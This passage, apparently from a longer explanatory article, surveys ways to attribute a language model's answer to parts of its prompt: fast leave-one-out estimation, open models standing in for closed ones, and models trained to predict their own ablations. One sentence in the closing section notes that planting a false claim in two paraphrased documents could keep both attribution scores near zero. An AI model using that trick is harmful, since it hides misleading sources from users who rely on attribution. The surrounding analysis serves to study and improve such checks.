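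The actual algorithm uses random complex numbers instead of 1 and −1, which makes the cancellation work for higher orders too. One call yields estimates for every token and every order up to a chosen limit. After several calls, the algorithm drops the most extreme estimates and averages the rest. It then computes exact scores for the tokens whose estimates seem least reliable by actually removing them from the input.

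The guarantee depends on a condition called stability, which requires the coefficients to shrink quickly from one order to the next. Let Tᵣ be the square root of the sum of the squares of all coefficients of order r. The theorem requires a constant α such that

Tᵣ ≤ α / 4ʳ for every r ≥ 1

Because the sum covers all tokens together, only a limited number of them can have a large effect, however long the prompt is. If the condition holds, all n estimates are within εα of the true values with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of calls is at most proportional to

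(√log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

or to n, if that is smaller. A direct adaptation of an earlier sketching method needs a number of calls proportional to 1/ε² and to log n, up to smaller factors. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed chance of failure, no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on their count by more than a constant factor.

That constant factor is large, at least in the proof. With ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the proof's settings give about 19,500 calls. If a prompt has fewer tokens than that, removing them one by one would take less computation, especially since each call takes more than an ordinary run does. Far fewer calls may be enough in practice, but that needs testing on long prompts.

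Liaw and colleagues describe their experiment as a minimal proof of concept. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 12 short news items and asked what colour a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item contained the answer. It also had the largest gradient, so they measured its effect by removing it. They used the algorithm to estimate the effects of the other 11, with eight random directions per trial. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those of the earlier method.

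Liaw and colleagues found that the coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires. But they kept the seventh item, which mattered most, present in every measurement, so the result does not cover that item. Exact leave-one-out takes only 12 removals for 12 items, and they acknowledge that it may be faster.

### Whether an open model can stand in for a closed one

AttriBoT needs the probability of a given response, and sketching needs access to the model's internals. Many commercial models offer neither. A natural workaround is to calculate the scores with an open model and assume they hold for the closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They had to leave out the GPT-5 and Claude families because those don't provide log-probabilities.

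Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each model, they removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, including the instructions, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". They then correlated one model's changes with another's across 27,516 sentences and squared the correlation. A value of 1 means a straight-line formula converts one model's scores exactly into the other's, and 0 means such a formula has no predictive value.

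| What they compared | Median over pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds for the full prompt) | 0.718 |
| Leave-one-out scores of sentences | 0.451 |
| Leave-one-out scores of single words | 0.168 |

Two models can therefore agree on the answers while depending on different parts of the prompt. Part of the agreement on predictions comes from both models getting the answer right. Among questions whose correct answer is "true", agreement on predictions drops to 0.498, close to the 0.428 for sentence scores.

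For sentences, the median was 0.451, far above the 0.175 from shuffled scores and far below the 0.913 or more from repeated runs of the same model. When an open model stood in for one behind an API, the median was 0.404, and values ranged from 0.031 to 0.555. This median includes some large Llama models that Chlenski and colleagues ran through an API and counted as closed.

These results look much worse than AttriBoT's correlations of 0.88 and 0.94, or 0.77 and 0.88 when squared. AttriBoT's small models came from the same family as the large one, and Liu and colleagues got somewhat worse results with small models from other families. The task probably matters too, since two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters reached only 0.561 on BoolQ.

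Chlenski and colleagues trace the disagreement to the direction in which a removal shifts the model's final hidden representation. The log-odds are the dot product of this representation and a fixed vector v, the difference between the output weights for "true" and "false". If removing a sentence changes the representation by Δz, then

score = |Δz| · |v| · cos(angle between Δz and v)

For sentences, the open models agreed well on the size of the shift (0.843) but poorly on the cosine (0.201). For words, agreement fell to 0.538 on the size and 0.019 on the cosine. Most shifts are nearly at right angles to v, so a slight turn can reverse the sign of the score. If v has length 1, a shift of length 10 changes the log-odds by 1 when the cosine is 0.1 and by −0.5 when it is −0.05. These figures don't explain why the models' representations move in different directions.

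Similar attention patterns in two models are not evidence that their leave-one-out scores are similar. The models' average attention agreed at 0.904, but one model's average attention explained only 0.2% of the variation in another model's leave-one-out scores.

An open model does better at the simpler task of finding the most influential sentence. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B as a stand-in for GPT-4o and selected the third of the prompts in which a single segment most strongly supported Qwen's answer. Qwen identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o in 82% of these prompts, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a method that counts shared words. It did so in 47% of the other prompts. Selecting the prompts on which Qwen was most confident did not help.

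### Training a model to predict its own ablations

One could ask the model what it would output without a passage, instead of actually removing the passage. Models that haven't been trained for this do it badly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce and MIT, tested whether such training helps.

They took multiple-choice exam questions and added a hint such as "Hint: The answer is B", with the letter chosen at random. They ran Qwen3-8B on each question with and without the hint, which they had worded so that it changed the answer in about half of the cases. They then trained a copy of the model, leaving the original unchanged, to predict whether the original's answer would change without the hint and what the new answer would be. For comparison, they trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen's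 answers. They also ran the experiment with Llama as the model to be explained, using a differently worded hint.

| Model that makes the prediction | Correct for Qwen | Correct for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the same model | 83.4% | 63.8% |
| The other model, also trained | 58.1% | 56.7% |
| Same model without this training | 8.9% | 8.1% |

Without training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint had made a difference in about half. Training clearly improves these predictions, and a model learns to predict itself better than another model learns to predict it.

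This need not mean that the copy can inspect its own computation. A copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer without the hint by answering the question itself, whereas Llama has to predict a different model's answer. The task is also much easier than scoring 200 passages, because the question specifies a single short hint and the model predicts only the new answer, not a change in probability. Removing one hint takes one extra run, so the prediction would save computation only if it also worked for many passages at once. Li, Guo and colleagues warn that users must still check such predictions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

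### What exact scores still miss

Even exact leave-one-out scores for all 200 passages can miss the evidence the model used for its answer. If two search results both report that the coating turns blue, both score close to zero because removing one leaves the other, as with the two words of praise in the film review. Testing every pair would detect the two passages in 19,900 runs, but if three passages contain the fact, it would be necessary to test 1,313,400 sets of three.

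Redundancy is a bigger problem here than in film reviews because search results often repeat one another. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before scoring. That works for copied text but can miss two articles that report the same fact in different words. Someone who plants a false claim in two such documents could keep both scores near zero.

Faster methods can also miss the duplicate. If the two reports are in different paragraphs, AttriBoT may discard both paragraphs in its first step. The sketching algorithm estimates the near-zero scores accurately, but its random directions are designed to cancel interactions such as b₁₂, which would reveal the duplicate.

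ContextCite treats duplicates differently. If it removes each passage with a probability of one half, the first report matters only when the second is missing, which is half of the time. Each report therefore gets roughly half of their joint effect. Liu and colleagues used exact leave-one-out scores as the standard, so this split would count as an error in their comparison, although a user who wants to find the source of an answer may prefer it.

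The second copy can also be in the model's weights. If the model learned a fact during training, removing the passage that states it may leave the response almost as probable as before, and cleaning up the prompt does not fix this. In that case, a more informative test is to edit the passage, for example by changing "blue" to "green", and see whether the answer changes with it.
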